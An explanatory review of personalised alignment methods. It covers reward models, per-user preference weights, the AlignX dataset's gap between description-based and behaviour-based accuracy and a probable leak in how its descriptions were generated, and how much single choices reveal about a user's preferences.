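# Inferring a user's preferences from behaviour and from stated descriptions in personalised alignment

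## What can a system know about a user, and how does a reward model use it?

Personalised alignment aims to fit the answers of a large language model (LLM) to the preferences of each user. In ordinary alignment, developers show many people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and use the pooled choices to train the model towards what people like on the whole. This works fairly well for qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as correctness, but less well for length, tone or technical depth. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about gene editing. One user wants efficacy rates and a frank account of the uncertainties, while another wants a simple comparison with an eraser that corrects mistakes. An answer written as a compromise would not quite give either user what they asked for.

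To personalise its responses, a system needs evidence about the particular user. This can be behaviour, which is what the user has chosen or written in the past, or a description, which is any text about what the user is like or wants. A reward model usually takes both kinds of evidence as input.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is a program, often a modified language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A higher reward means people should like the answer more. Developers can use rewards to train a chatbot by trial and error (reinforcement learning), or have the chatbot write several answers and show the user only the one with the highest reward.

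Few people could give an answer a reward of 2.3 and mean the same by it next week. They can say which of two answers they like better, so the training data consist of comparison pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one the person preferred. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

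Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer a has a reward of 2 and answer b a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a will be preferred 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes this difference as the log-odds of the preference, which in the first example is the logarithm of 0.73/0.27.

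Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b, so a confident wrong prediction raises the penalty much more than a confident right one lowers it.

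### Two users with opposite tastes

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe what happens when User A prefers a formal answer to a casual one and User B prefers the reverse. A shared reward model gives each answer the same reward for every user. If both users contribute equally to the training data, the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance that each user will prefer the formal answer, even though each user's choice is perfectly predictable. If 70% of the choices favour the formal answer, the best shared difference in reward is about 0.85, and the model ranks the formal answer first for every user, including those who prefer the casual one.

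The remedy is to give each user u a separate reward function, r_u, and leave the rest of the formula alone:

P(user u prefers a to b) = σ(r_u(a) − r_u(b))

Nobody has enough data to train a separate reward model for each user, so most methods share a large part of the model across users. Lee and colleagues use r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y), where x is a prompt and y is an answer. φ is a list of scores on several qualities, the same for all users, and w_u is a short list of user u's weights on those qualities. For example, formality could be the only quality, with a score of +1 for the formal answer and −1 for the casual one. If User A has a weight of 1.5, the two rewards are 1.5 and −1.5, and applying the logistic function to their difference gives a 95% chance that A picks the formal answer. If User B has a weight of −1.5, the chance is 5%.

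The sign of a weight gives the preference direction, which is whether a user wants more of a quality, less of it, or is neutral. Some methods, including that of Lee and colleagues, allow only weights of zero or more, so they need a separate score for "casual" to represent User B at all. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared signed and non-negative weights on 60 artificial users whose tastes they had set. With a single shared quality, an earlier method with non-negative weights picked the preferred answer in 51% of unseen pairs, which is about chance, while their own method with signed weights picked it in 89%.

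In the same artificial population, users took opposite sides on 37% of the distinct pairs of answers. A single reward function fitted to all users reached 52% accuracy on unseen pairs, while separate functions fitted to each user reached 91%.

Eldagla and colleagues' method did much less well on data from real people. The user-specific part of the model did not reliably improve prediction on either PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, or Community Alignment, a five-country dataset. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can recover a strong signal from that amount of data. But the test relied on the internal representations of one 2024 reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and could still have missed a fainter preference or one that those representations encode differently.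 Even if users differ in taste, a system may not be able to learn the difference from the records it has.

### What the records contain

Ines is an invented user, a 34-year-old civil engineer in Porto. She once asked a chatbot how a heat pump works and was shown two answers. She chose the one that was three sentences long over a page-long explanation of the thermodynamics. On a renovation forum, she wrote, "Fine, but what does it cost to run in January?" In the chatbot's settings, she asked for brief answers with sources. An LLM has also written a profile of her based on her past choices. The table sorts this information by form and origin.

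| Input | In Ines's case | Form | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison pair | The short heat-pump answer, chosen over the long one | Choice | Behaviour |
| User-generated text | Her forum post about running costs | Text by the user | Behaviour |
| Demographic attributes | 34, Portugal, civil engineer | Description | Facts about the user |
| Stated preference | "Brief answers, with sources" | Description | The user's own account |
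| Model-written profile | "Likes concise, practical explanations and has little patience for theory" | Description | Behaviour |

Comparison pairs are the only input that includes a rejected alternative. Some are less direct than the heat-pump case. PRISM participants rated answers on a scale from 1 to 100, and Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, turned those ratings into pairs, leaving out pairs with nearly equal ratings. User-generated text, such as Ines's forum post, includes no rejected alternative. The post shows an interest in running costs, but whether she would want them in every answer about heating is a guess.

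The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead. The reward model receives a description that reads like something Ines might have said about herself, but all the information about her in it came from her choices. The LLM that wrote the profile may have organised that information, or filled gaps with assumptions about people who choose as she does, but it had no other information about her. Such profiles are common. Ryan and colleagues have an LLM propose reasons for a user's past choices and condense those reasons into a "persona". *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a similar step, in which an LLM summarises users' chat histories because the training data included no profiles. When a study finds that a persona works better than a raw history, it may have compared two treatments of the same behavioural evidence rather than comparing behaviour with what users say about themselves.

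Ryan and colleagues compared personas inferred from users' choices with what the users said they wanted. They could do this because PRISM participants had each written a sentence or two on what they most wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona and a statement seemed to come from the same person. For personas by Llama 3.3 70B, it found a match in 56% of true pairings, but also in 46–47% of random ones. The personas therefore reflect some of what users had asked for, but they are no substitute for a stated preference.

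Papers do not always draw the line between stated descriptions and behaviour in the same place. Guan and colleagues separate explicit preferences, which users state directly, from implicit ones, which a system must infer. They count demographic attributes as implicit evidence, along with posts and choices. That makes sense for their purpose, since knowing that a user is a civil engineer does not directly reveal which answers they prefer. But a result about "implicit" evidence can then reflect occupation and age as much as behaviour.

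### Inference first, then use

Most methods use information about a user in two steps, whatever form it takes. The first step, preference inference, turns the signals s that the system holds on the user, such as a persona, a chat history or some labelled pairs, into z, a representation of what the user prefers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, write this step as z = f(s). In the second step, the system uses z either to write an answer y to a new prompt x, y = g(x, z), or to score an existing answer, r(x, y, z).

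The representation z can take several forms. Lee and colleagues in effect use the list of weights w_u. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a vector, a list of numbers without individual meanings, which goes into the reward model with the prompt and the answer. Chen and colleagues argue for plain language. A vector works only with the model trained to use it, whereas any LLM can use a description such as "likes concise, practical explanations", including commercial LLMs whose internals are closed. Other systems have almost no separate inference step. They paste the user's history into the prompt, and the LLM infers and applies the preference in a single step.

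The scheme assumes that preferences are fairly stable, so that one z will serve for many prompts. Guan and colleagues point out that a user may want a professional tone for a technical question and warmth in casual talk, and a single weight for "professional" would not distinguish the two. Final accuracy also doesn't show why a system predicts badly from Ines's choices. The choices may have contained little information, f may have failed to extract it, or the second step may not have used a good z.

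### Three kinds of accuracy

Nearly all studies in this field report the percentage of pairs a model got right, but they do not all count the same thing.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen comparison pairs in which r_u is higher for the answer that the user preferred. Guessing gives 50%, and the size of the margin is irrelevant. The figure depends heavily on the choice of pairs. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 78% on PRISM for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B with no information about individual users. Comparable models built on Llama 3 reached only 62–64% in the study by Ryan and colleagues. A likely reason for the gap is that Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five LLMs disagreed, which removed the easy ones. Model size is a less likely explanation, because smaller models do not usually outperform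 larger ones by this much.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM that reads the prompt, both answers and perhaps some information about the user, then predicts which answer the user would prefer. Its accuracy is also the share of pairs it gets right, but it need not have been trained on such pairs and may not produce a reward at all. On PRISM, with Llama 3.1 8B, Ryan and colleagues measured 52.8% for a judge with no user information and 55.2% for one with a persona and examples of past choices. A reward model that they had trained on other PRISM data, also without user information, reached 64.3%. Its lead over the second judge probably reflects thousands of training examples from the same source, rather than any harm from knowing about the user. A model that compares answers well may also be less useful for scoring them. *RRC* (2026) trained both types of model on the same data with LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.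 The model that compared answers ranked them much better than the one that scored them, but brought only marginal gains when its output served as a reward for training a chatbot.

"Alignment accuracy" involves neither a reward model nor a judge. It looks at the probabilities that the answering model itself assigns to the two answers, and so, as Guan and colleagues note, it is available only for models that expose them. In the version that matters most here, the test is whether information about the user shifts probability towards the preferred answer, compared with a reference model that lacks the information. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, a pair counts as correct if

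log π(y⁺ | x, z) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x) > log π(y⁻ | x, z) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)

where π is the model with the user information z and π_ref is the reference. The same difference of shifts sits inside the training objective of Chen and colleagues. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and the personalised model gives −112 and −98. The preferred answer has gained 8 and the rejected one 2, so the pair counts as correct. The personalised model would still be over a million times more likely to write the rejected answer.

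Long answers have low probabilities simply because they are long, and the subtraction removes that effect by comparing each answer with its own starting point. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) instead averages the log-probability over the words and word fragments of each answer, which can rank the same pair differently. If π has had extra training that π_ref has not, some of the shift may come from learning what people like in general. Only comparing the model with itself under another user's z, or with no z, isolates what it gained from knowing the user.

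Rezk and colleagues compared the pairwise accuracy of several reward models with "policy accuracy", the share of pairs ranked correctly by the combined score that steers a chatbot as it writes. On a dataset of summaries, with small SmolLM2 models, the two measures were weakly correlated, with a rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One method had a pairwise accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50–55%, depending on the size of the chatbot. Another had a pairwise accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%.

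## How large is the measured gap between descriptions and behaviour?

On the AlignX dataset, a trained model leaned towards the preferred answer in 91% of test cases when it had a description of the user, but in only 58–60% when it had the user's comments or past choices. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the dataset and reported this gap, and a second team found nearly the same gap with a smaller model. The descriptions had an unusual advantage because an LLM wrote each one after seeing the two answers in the test case and knowing which would count as correct. If a lead of more than 30 percentage points also held for real users, developers would do better to ask people about themselves than to study what they do.

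### How AlignX makes its users

AlignX contains 1,311,622 examples. About 93% come from Reddit, a discussion site where many people reply to the same post, and the rest come from three existing alignment datasets. Li and colleagues used no records of Reddit readers' choices, and they discarded usernames for privacy. Because they could not follow real users from one post to the next, they built artificial users from the replies.

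An LLM, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first scored each reply on 90 qualities. The list includes the Big Five personality traits, psychological needs such as autonomy and order, qualities such as truthfulness from earlier alignment work, age group, gender, and 43 interests ranging from parenting to camping. Each quality has three possible levels. For extraversion, the LLM could answer that the reply suggested high extraversion, suggested low extraversion, or was not enough to tell.

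A clustering method then sorted the replies to each post into three groups with similar scores. Li and colleagues picked two groups at random, took one reply from each, and labelled one reply preferred and the other rejected. For each quality j, the artificial user's preference direction follows from the scores of the two replies:

direction_j = sign(score_j(preferred) − score_j(rejected))

If the preferred reply scores higher on directness, for example, the user wants more directness, and if the two replies score equally, the user is neutral. The random labelling is useful because it makes a reply that most people would like no more likely to be the preferred one than a reply that most people would hate. A model that knows nothing about the user should therefore be right about half the time.

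Li and colleagues also built a history for each user. For user-generated text, they searched other posts for replies with scores similar to those of the preferred reply. For comparison pairs, they searched for pairs in which both replies resembled their counterparts in the target pair. They kept 16 examples of each kind and required the history to agree with the target pair on the direction of at least one quality. Each user's history therefore probably combines comments written by different people.

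The description came from the target pair itself. An LLM read the post and both replies, then wrote a short description of someone likely to prefer the first reply and dislike the second. Li and colleagues call this description demographic information, but it usually mixes demographics with personality and taste.

In one example, a parent asks for advice about a ten-year-old daughter who has ADHD and several learning disabilities but loves theatre. One reply is warm and suggests building on her strengths. The artificial user prefers the other, which tells the parent to get professional help and stop expecting miracles from strangers on the internet. The user's history consists of a sarcastic comment about potty training and a choice between two tips for getting a stubborn boy out of nappies. The user's description is "young executive with low agreeableness" who likes direct communication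 and "dislikes emotions". Anyone who reads the description can pick the harsh reply at once. The sarcastic comment is a decent hint, but the choice between the two tips hardly helps.

### What the trained models scored

Li and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these examples, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The in-context model receives the user's description, comments or past choices in its prompt. For the preference-bridged model, another LLM first converts this information into preference directions, and the model instead receives a list of the directions that aren't neutral, such as "Low Agreeableness" or "Likes parenting".

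The test set has 3,716 cases. For the behavioural inputs, each case came with four comments or four comparison pairs. The table gives alignment accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training data | Comments | Comparison pairs | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None from AlignX | 50.32 | 50.11 | 48.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None from AlignX | 50.75 | 50.00 | 51.80 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | None from AlignX | 47.66 | 48.14 | 48.84 |
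| In-context | 7% | 54.28 | 53.07 | 86.92 |
| In-context | 100% | 59.63 | 58.48 | 91.44 |
| Preference-bridged | 7% | 55.68 | 57.16 | 72.63 |
| Preference-bridged | 100% | 57.83 | 59.66 | 88.46 |

After full training, the in-context model scored 32 points higher with descriptions than with comments, and 33 points higher than with comparison pairs. The gap was about as large with 7% of the training data, though every score was worse. For the preference-bridged model, the gap grew from 15–17 points with the smaller training set to 29–31 with the full one, so the size of the gap depends partly on the method and the amount of training.

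The behavioural results are low, but 58% is clearly above chance, because the 95% margin of error with 3,716 cases is about 1.6 points either way. Li and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected replies in users' histories, and swapped the correct answers to match. The in-context model changed its ranking accordingly in 37% of cases and the preference-bridged model in 51%, compared with 3–8% for the untrained models. The trained models do respond to behaviour, but often too weakly to change which answer they rank higher.

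The first three rows of the table cannot prove that untrained models are unable to use a description at all, because this version of alignment accuracy gives the reference model the same input as the model under test. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) specify this in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, so the reference terms in the formula are log π_ref(y | x, z) rather than log π_ref(y | x).

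The reference model, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also given the description. When the model under test is an untrained Llama 3, the formula therefore compares two similar models with the same information. If they use it equally well, the result will be close to 50%, however well or badly that is. The figures for trained models are easier to interpret because they measure how much better a model uses the information after training. They also barely depend on the choice of reference model. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference, the in-context model scored 57.80% from comments, 57.64% from comparison pairs and 90.93% from descriptions.

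Larger untrained models did better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to choose between the two replies. In a test that mixed different combinations of the three inputs, GPT-4 Turbo was right in 63.56% of cases, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 66.79% and DeepSeek-R1 in 68.12%. These results don't separate descriptions from behaviour, so they can't be used to measure the gap between them.

Alignment accuracy is also only an indirect measure of what a user would notice. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the answers that the in-context model wrote for AlignX users to those of untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 60% of comparisons. Four human annotators preferred the in-context model's answers in 46% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 38%, and called the rest ties. Li and colleagues did not split these results by input either, so the gap of more than 30 points was measured only in the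 probabilities that a model assigns to existing replies, and not in the quality of the answers it writes.

### Would correct preference directions solve the problem?

On the same mixture of inputs, the fully trained preference-bridged model had an alignment accuracy of 71.10%. When Li and colleagues replaced the inferred preference directions with the true ones, accuracy rose to 91.36%. They conclude that the main bottleneck is inferring preferences, not the step that uses the inferred preferences.

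The rise is very uneven across the three inputs. True directions give 91.36% whichever input they replace. The model already reached 88.46% with descriptions, so it gained only 2.9 points there, compared with 34 points with comments and 32 with comparison pairs. If inference is the bottleneck, it is a bottleneck almost entirely for behaviour. Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to an LLM that infers too many preferences where the user should be neutral.

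But the "true" directions are computed from the same pair of replies that the model has to judge, by subtracting the rejected reply's scores from the preferred reply's, so they are not an independent record of what a user likes. Every difference between the two replies is treated as a preference for the correct answer, so none of the directions can count against it.

A correct profile of a real person can include preferences that conflict with their choice. Suppose Ines, the invented engineer from Porto, likes short answers and sources. She sees a short answer without sources and a long one with three, and she chooses the short one. A correct profile would still include her liking for sources, which favours the answer she rejected. Directions made with the AlignX method would say that she prefers short answers *without* sources. Her choice would therefore be easier to predict from those directions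 than from her real tastes.

The 91.36% accuracy mostly reflects the model's ability to match a list of qualities to the reply the list came from, so it is not a good estimate of what a system could achieve if it inferred preferences perfectly. Accuracy was lower on UF-P-4, another dataset in the same study. Each of its test cases concerns one general quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and the preferred answer always has more of it. Supplying the correct direction raised the same model's accuracy from 53.09% to 64.00%. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in other ways, but knowing one general preference was clearly less useful than having a full list of the differences between the two replies.

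Li and colleagues' conclusion could still be right. Their model handles a list of preferences much better than a handful of comments, and something has to turn the comments into such a list. But the experiment doesn't establish how much accuracy would improve with better inference.

### The same gap in a smaller model

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while evaluating POPI, a method that trains one LLM to summarise a user for another. They used about 92,000 training examples, or 7% of AlignX, and the same number of test cases as Li and colleagues. Their reference model saw only the post, so their figures include the full gain from information about the user, with or without training. The results are in per cent.

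| What the answering model received | Trained on AlignX? | Comments | Comparison pairs | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original input | No | 49.06 | 49.33 | 58.27 |
| The original input | Yes | 57.36 | 55.95 | 92.51 |
| The 90 preference directions | Yes | 58.76 | 59.78 | 87.88 |
| A summary by POPI | No | 50.92 | 50.22 | 60.37 |
| A summary by POPI | Yes | 54.45 | 52.51 | 90.44 |

With the original input, descriptions led by 35–37 points after training. The first row also shows something that Li and colleagues' measure could not, which is that a small model with no training on AlignX already got some use out of descriptions and none out of behaviour. The descriptions did not lead because they were longer. They added an average of 105 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt, while the comments added 1,048 and the comparison pairs 1,501.

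Replacing the original inputs with preference directions narrowed the gap to 28–29 points. Accuracy from comparison pairs rose by nearly four points, while accuracy from descriptions fell by more than four, perhaps because the directions left out some of the information in the descriptions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as the one between comments and pairs, may not mean much. A gap of 35 points is more likely to be meaningful, and it appears in two studies that used models of different sizes and different reference inputs.

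The two teams' results agree, so they aren't an accident of one training run. A fault in the dataset could still explain them, because both teams used descriptions produced by the same procedure.

### How the answer gets into the description

Suppose Ines chooses a three-sentence answer about heat pumps over a page of thermodynamics. An LLM receives both answers and her choice, and describes her as a busy engineer with no patience for theory. A second model then uses the description to predict which answer she chose. It will nearly always be right. It would also be right if she had chosen the long answer, because the LLM would then have described a curious reader who enjoys physics. The second model can therefore do very well on this test even if the description contains no information about Ines beyond this one choice.

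AlignX produces its descriptions in the same way, in both the training examples and the test cases. Li and colleagues' algorithm gives the LLM the preferred reply, the rejected reply and the preference directions of the pair, and requires the description to express those directions. They had labelled one reply as preferred at random, so the description could not capture any earlier fact about the user. It can predict the label only because the LLM had been given the label when it wrote the description. This objection is an inference from the published method, and Li and colleagues do not report it as a problem.

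Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, measured how well this kind of description works when it isn't based on a particular user. They gave LLMs a prompt and two answers from existing preference datasets and asked for a one-sentence persona of someone who would prefer one of the answers. GPT-4o then read the persona and chose between the same two answers. With personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, it picked the intended answer 91% of the time. Accuracy was only about six points lower for personas of people who would prefer the less popular answer. An LLM can evidently invent a reader to suit either answer, and another LLM can usually infer the answer from that description.

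Balepur and colleagues wanted such personas for training, where it makes sense to base them on the answers. They warned that personas based on the test answers could "leak signals" about those answers, so they also ran tests with personas from the training examples with the most similar prompts. They also told the LLM not to copy exact phrases from the answers, a rule that the AlignX prompt doesn't include.

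Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on AlignX, took a related precaution in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*. They asked an LLM to summarise a user's preferences in a way that would help to explain one of the user's later choices. They showed the LLM both options but hid which one the user had picked, because seeing it could have let the LLM take a shortcut. They were creating training data, but the same precaution matters even more in a test.

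The published figures don't show how many of the 91 points depend on the leak. A description of a real person might also predict choices well if it happens to cover the right preferences. Testing newer models would not settle this. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger one would probably infer more from the comments, but it would also be better at spotting the answer in the description.

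### The behavioural examples have problems too

Li and colleagues also selected the comments and past choices knowing the correct answer. This should make them more useful than a real user's recent history, which may be about unrelated topics. Even so, their connection to the test pair can be very loose.

The selection relies on cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers match. Each reply has three positions for each of the 90 qualities, with a one in the position for its level and zeros in the other two. If two replies have the same level on m qualities, the similarity is

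m / (√90 × √90) = m / 90

Li and colleagues kept examples with a similarity above 0.6, so the replies had to match on more than 54 of the 90 qualities. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because two replies also match on an interest when neither shows any sign of it. For example, a comment about nappies and a comment about school count as matching on painting, weddings and camping. With 43 interests on the list, replies can get many of the matches they need without having anything noticeable in common.

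The history and the target pair must also agree on the direction of at least one quality, but this rule guarantees very little. A set of four examples might contain one relevant preference and dozens of irrelevant ones, with nothing to show which is relevant. By contrast, an LLM writes the description after comparing the two replies, so the description can focus on how they differ.

AlignX builds each user from different people's comments, so those comments have in common only what the scoring captured. A real user's comments also share a voice, opinions and perhaps a recurring complaint, which may predict choices even if none of them fits one of the 90 qualities. The 58–60% figure could therefore be too low for real behaviour, while the selection by similarity could make it too high. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

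Results on another dataset, P-Soups, suggest that inferring preferences from past choices does not typically give such low scores. Its users want more or less of three qualities (expertise, informativeness and style), and Li and colleagues again gave the models four comparison pairs per case. The preference-bridged model scored 81.69%, against 59.66% from four pairs on AlignX, although it had not been trained on those three qualities as such. Four choices can be quite informative when they all concern the same obvious difference. The in-context model's results on P-Soups were less steady, falling from 76.54% to 63.33% as its training data from AlignX increased.

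### How Li and colleagues defend the data

In the 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues call the information about users "inferred proxies" from past interactions, not verified self-reports. The 2025 version had no such statement. This caveat is useful but doesn't quite fit the descriptions, which come from the target pair rather than from anything the user did earlier. Elsewhere in the paper, they still refer to "self-reported demographic attributes". They also say that AlignX is primarily a testbed because it contains little real interaction between users and LLMs.

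Their other defence is that they checked the LLM that did the labelling. Four people labelled the preference directions of 500 random examples, and the LLM agreed with their consensus 85.07% of the time, fairly close to the 90.37% agreement among the people themselves. The 2025 version reported similar figures, 84.15% and 90.83%, from 100 examples. When GPT-4 Turbo relabelled 100 examples, 84.78% of its directions matched the originals. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 write alternative descriptions, then translated both sets into preference directions, which agreed 92.86% of the time.

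Four evaluators rated 500 descriptions for groundedness, comprehensiveness, consistency, bias and safety. The average score was 8.82 out of 10. The evaluators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These are reasonable checks for whether the labels are arbitrary or whether another LLM would have produced very different ones. Leakage is a separate problem, and a high groundedness score may even be a bad sign, because a description reveals more of the answer when it reflects the difference between the two replies more faithfully.

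The checks also don't show that the personal details are true of people who like such replies. The instructions to the LLM include a worked example about a post on why young adults are not having children. The preferred reply talks about trying to get a decent job and perhaps move out of one's parents' house. The sample description presents the person who would prefer this reply as an ambitious founder of a tech startup, though neither reply mentions startups. It also mentions independence and challenging traditional views on parenting, which are much more likely to help a model choose between the replies. A high score from such descriptions is therefore no evidence that age or occupation predicts taste. Testing that would require studies of real people.

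### What remains of the gap

The experiments provide good evidence that a fairly small model can learn to apply a relevant description. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both scored around 90% when given a few lines of text containing the preferences that mattered for the pair of answers. Obtaining such an apt description would be harder than using it to rank two answers.

Chen and colleagues used POPI to condense the comparison pairs into summaries averaging 128 tokens, and a model trained to use these summaries scored 52.51%. When POPI summarised the AlignX descriptions, which averaged only 105 tokens, the summaries averaged 188 tokens and the score was 90.44%. Both sets of summaries were short, plain-language accounts of the user written by an LLM, but they drew on different source material, so descriptions do not owe their lead simply to being brief and readable. Chen and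 colleagues suspect that summarising the pairs also lost useful information, since the trained model scored 55.95% with the original pairs.

Better summaries of a user's behaviour can make predictions of their preferences much more accurate. Liu and colleagues tested behavioural evidence alone on AlignX. They measured how often an LLM judge chose the right reply from two, rather than the alignment accuracy used in the tables above. Qwen3-8B was right in 59.63% of cases when it read the raw history and 65.90% when it read summaries by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy was 75.03% with summaries by AlignXplore+, a version of Qwen3-8B that Liu and colleagues had trained to write them.

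The summaries also worked with models not used in training, reaching 73.90% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 69.90% with GPT-OSS-20B. When Liu and colleagues removed the rejected replies from the histories, accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell to 63.76%, so the model had relied heavily on those replies.

Liu and colleagues did not test the AlignX descriptions and used a different accuracy measure, so the remaining gap can't be calculated by subtracting 75 from 91. Their result does show that the histories contained considerably more information than the earlier models used. However, some of the improvement may be specific to the dataset, because AlignXplore+ trained on about 80,000 examples from AlignX, enough to learn something about how Li and colleagues constructed their artificial users as well as how to infer a preference.

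## Why does a choice or a comment leave the preference uncertain?

Even a perfect summary can recover only what a user's history contains, and one choice or comment usually fits several preferences. Ines, the hypothetical engineer, chose a three-sentence answer about heat pumps over a page of thermodynamics. She may have done so because she likes short answers, dislikes theory, spotted a mistake in the long answer, or was reading on her phone between meetings.

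### Which difference mattered?

Two answers to one question nearly always differ in several ways, so a user's choice between them can have several explanations. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, although a fondness for names near the start of the alphabet would explain the choice equally well. People rule out that explanation because they know roughly why students choose universities. The standard Bradley-Terry model does not include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference that its features capture as an equally plausible cause.

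The arithmetic of training shows how the credit spreads. If a user's reward is a weighted sum of scores, w · φ, one training step on one comparison pair changes the weights by

η · (1 − p) · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

where p is the probability that the model gave to the user's choice and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each quality gains weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on it, whether or not the user cared.

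Suppose a user picks a short, blunt, technical answer over a long, warm, plain one. Short, blunt and technical each score +1, and their opposites score −1. If the weights start at zero, the predicted probability of this choice, p, is 0.5, and a learning rate of η = 0.1 raises all three weights to 0.1. The model then predicts that the user will prefer a long, blunt, technical answer to a short, warm, plain one, because the long answer has two of the three positively weighted traits. But if the user cares only about length, they will prefer the short one.

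The same problem arises in robotics. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes training a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these data perfectly using colour alone, and then score a small red box above a large blue one. A short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", makes clear that the preference is about size. A method that trained on reasons as well as choices reached up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of the baselines when conditions changed after training.

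The reasons people give for a choice may be less useful for predicting their choice on a different topic. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model with the same feature weights for everyone predicted 65.59% of people's choices between AI answers. Letting the weights vary with the reasons people reported did not improve accuracy, which changed by −0.05 percentage points.

Chatbot answers are also harder to break down into separate qualities than boxes are. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) warns that the answers in a random pair may differ mostly in fluency or formatting rather than in the quality of interest. Wojtowicz and colleagues had an LLM, Qwen3-32B, name 10 to 15 qualities on which people might choose in each of four domains. These qualities captured 15–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for LLM answers.

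The qualities for LLM answers, which included conciseness, structure and depth, also overlapped the most. On a scale where 1 means a quality is unrelated to the others, they averaged 0.54, compared with 0.84–0.90 in the other domains. When qualities tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which one a user is choosing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then tested whether better attribution improves prediction. About 150 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and a similar number chose between films. A preference model that used only the ten named qualities was 8.1 points more accurate on the dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on the films than one that used only ten random directions in the same data. So the choices contained usable information that a model with a poor set of candidate causes would have missed. But ten unnamed directions, selected because they captured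 the most variation, did about as well on films, so naming the qualities may not be what helped.

In other groups, participants could remove any of the model's explanations of their choices that they disagreed with. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points on the dilemmas but lowered it by 0.7 points on the films.

A comparison would be cleaner if the two texts differed in only one quality, but chatbot users rarely see such pairs. *PrefPalette* (2025) describes making them with Llama 3 405B, which rewrites a text to change only, say, its formality.

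### How much one choice narrows the possibilities

Bayes' rule gives the best possible inference from a choice if the assumptions are right. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the user's choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) applies the rule to pairwise choices and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability of each choice.

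Take the same short, blunt, technical answer and assume that the user cares about exactly one of the three qualities, in one direction or the other. That makes six hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 1/6. Assume also that users follow their preference 80% of the time. The choice then has a probability of 0.8 if the user wants short, blunt or technical answers, and 0.2 if the user wants long, warm or plain ones. The probability of "wants short" becomes

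0.8 / (3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.27

"Wants blunt" and "wants technical" also rise to 0.27, so the choice has done nothing to separate the three.

Now the user picks a short, warm, plain answer over a long, blunt, technical one. After the first choice, this had a probability of only 44%, so it is a mild surprise. "Wants short" is the only hypothesis that fits both choices, and "wants long" is the only one that fits neither. The other four each fit one. The probability of "wants short" is now

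0.8² / (0.8² + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2²) = 0.48

Even after two choices that both favour the short answer, the odds are slightly against the correct explanation.

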